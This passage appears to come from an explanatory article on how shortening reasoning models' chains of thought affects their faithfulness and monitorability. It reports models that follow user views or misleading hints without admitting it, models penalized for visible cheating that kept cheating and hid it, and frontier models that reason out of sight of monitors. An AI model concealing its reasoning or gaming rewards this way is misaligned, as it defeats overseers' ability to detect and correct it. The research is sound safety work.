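Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Think on 2,223 contest problems, using three kinds of length pressure: a fixed response limit, a requested length, as in L1, and the comparison within a group that Moonshot used for Kimi k1.5. They tested the L1 models with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 combinations of model and length setting.

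To measure faithfulness, they asked how well a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Three other models played the observer. They saw the model's answer about one patient, for example, and predicted its answer about another patient with slightly different test results. If their accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the chain of thought and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

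$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

An improvement from 70% to 79% closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction, so it scores 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. These are some of the results:

| Model | Length pressure | Reduction in length | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | L1 | About 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Within the group | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
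| Qwen3-8B | Within the group | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed limit | 42% | No reduction |

Missing text explains only part of the losses in faithfulness. After training, the models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can help an observer predict an answer that varies at random. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

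One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the rest, and its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with 1,000 tokens requested, it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so although the text was legible, it had become a poor guide to the model's predictions.

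Monitorability held up better. In one set of tests, the prompt indicated what a user wanted to hear, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had changed its answer to match. No trained model's monitorability score fell more than 0.08 below its starting value, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarizing the user's views.

In the other tests, a medical question came with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with 512 tokens requested, all three L1 models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the misleading sentence, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues but described them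 as agreeing with its own clinical reasoning, so the monitor had no evidence that they had influenced the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting points, so some of these changes may come from further training on mathematics rather than the length pressure. The comparison between L1's three settings avoids this problem because the same trained model is used at all three. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability at 3,000 tokens and more at each shorter setting. Heavy compression can evidently remove the admission that a monitor needs, at least on this task.

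Shortening a model's reasoning can change its behaviour as well as what a reader can see. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing chains of thought often made models less safe, more likely to invent facts or less reliable across languages. The damage varied by method, and a training variant designed to protect these qualities shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

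### Solving problems without writing

The models in these experiments had 4 to 8 billion parameters and probably needed to write out most of their reasoning, but larger models increasingly do not. In tests before release, AISI found that frontier models solve harder and harder problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 compares this to mental arithmetic in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It reports AISI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written reasoning that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models tested.

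In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. The first, solving problems without a chain of thought, improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The second, controlling what the chain of thought contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text.

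The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither measures length. Even so, their conclusion is more worrying than the one from December 2025, because they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The two findings about reinforcement learning are compatible, since a model can get better at controlling its reasoning text without using that ability to hide anything, and a monitor would then work as well as before.

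Until recently, models had little control over what their chains of thought contained. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this weakness as reassuring. By December, AISI found that newer models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Long reasoning may therefore offer some protection, because a model has to avoid the subject for longer.

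GPT-6 Astra also did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, according to its system card (the safety document published with a model), as quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*. Safety researchers say that it reasons less in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). But reasoning length is an unreliable guide to monitorability here too. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding text. When the number of passes doubled from four to eight, changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in reasoning length.

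Unwritten reasoning could make length penalties riskier than the small-model experiments suggest. When a model needs its written steps, removing them lowers its accuracy, which developers notice and the reward penalizes. If the model can do the same steps internally, it can drop them from the text and still earn the full reward. Nobody seems to have tested whether length penalties have this effect on frontier models.

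### Penalties on what the reasoning says

Penalizing the content of a model's reasoning is more clearly dangerous than penalizing its length. In an experiment that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized signs of cheating in models' written reasoning. The models kept cheating but hid their intention.

That experiment penalized content, not length, so it is not evidence that length penalties make models conceal things. A length penalty rewards leaving out an admission no more than leaving out a repeated check of the same length. But an admission rarely helps a model reach the correct answer, so under a strong enough penalty it may disappear along with the filler, as it did in some of the medical tests at 512 tokens.

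### Long traces are hard to review too

Keeping every token doesn't guarantee good oversight either. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read a 10,000-token chain of thought, and could easily miss one worrying sentence among a dozen repeated checks. A monitoring model reads faster, but each token it reads costs money.

*Ring-Zero* reports that its model's relatively short chains of thought are easier to follow. The researchers paired the model's reasoning on all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 with reasoning from GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. For each pair, a judge model chose the response with stronger logic, clearer wording and fewer flaws. It preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning to that of each other model by a wide margin. On the problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others.

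The shorter text also seems to have kept the steps that matter. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's responses, compared with 72.6 after training on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. A weaker model could hardly have learned so much from reasoning with large gaps, although Ring-Zero was also the stronger teacher.

The comparison doesn't isolate length, since Ring-Zero also divides its work into numbered steps, which the judge probably favored. No people took part, so the claim that human readers find the reasoning easier to follow rests on a model's preferences. A more direct test would give reviewers the same model's reasoning from before and after the researchers condensed it, plant an error or an unsafe plan in some of the responses, and count how many the reviewers catch in a fixed time.
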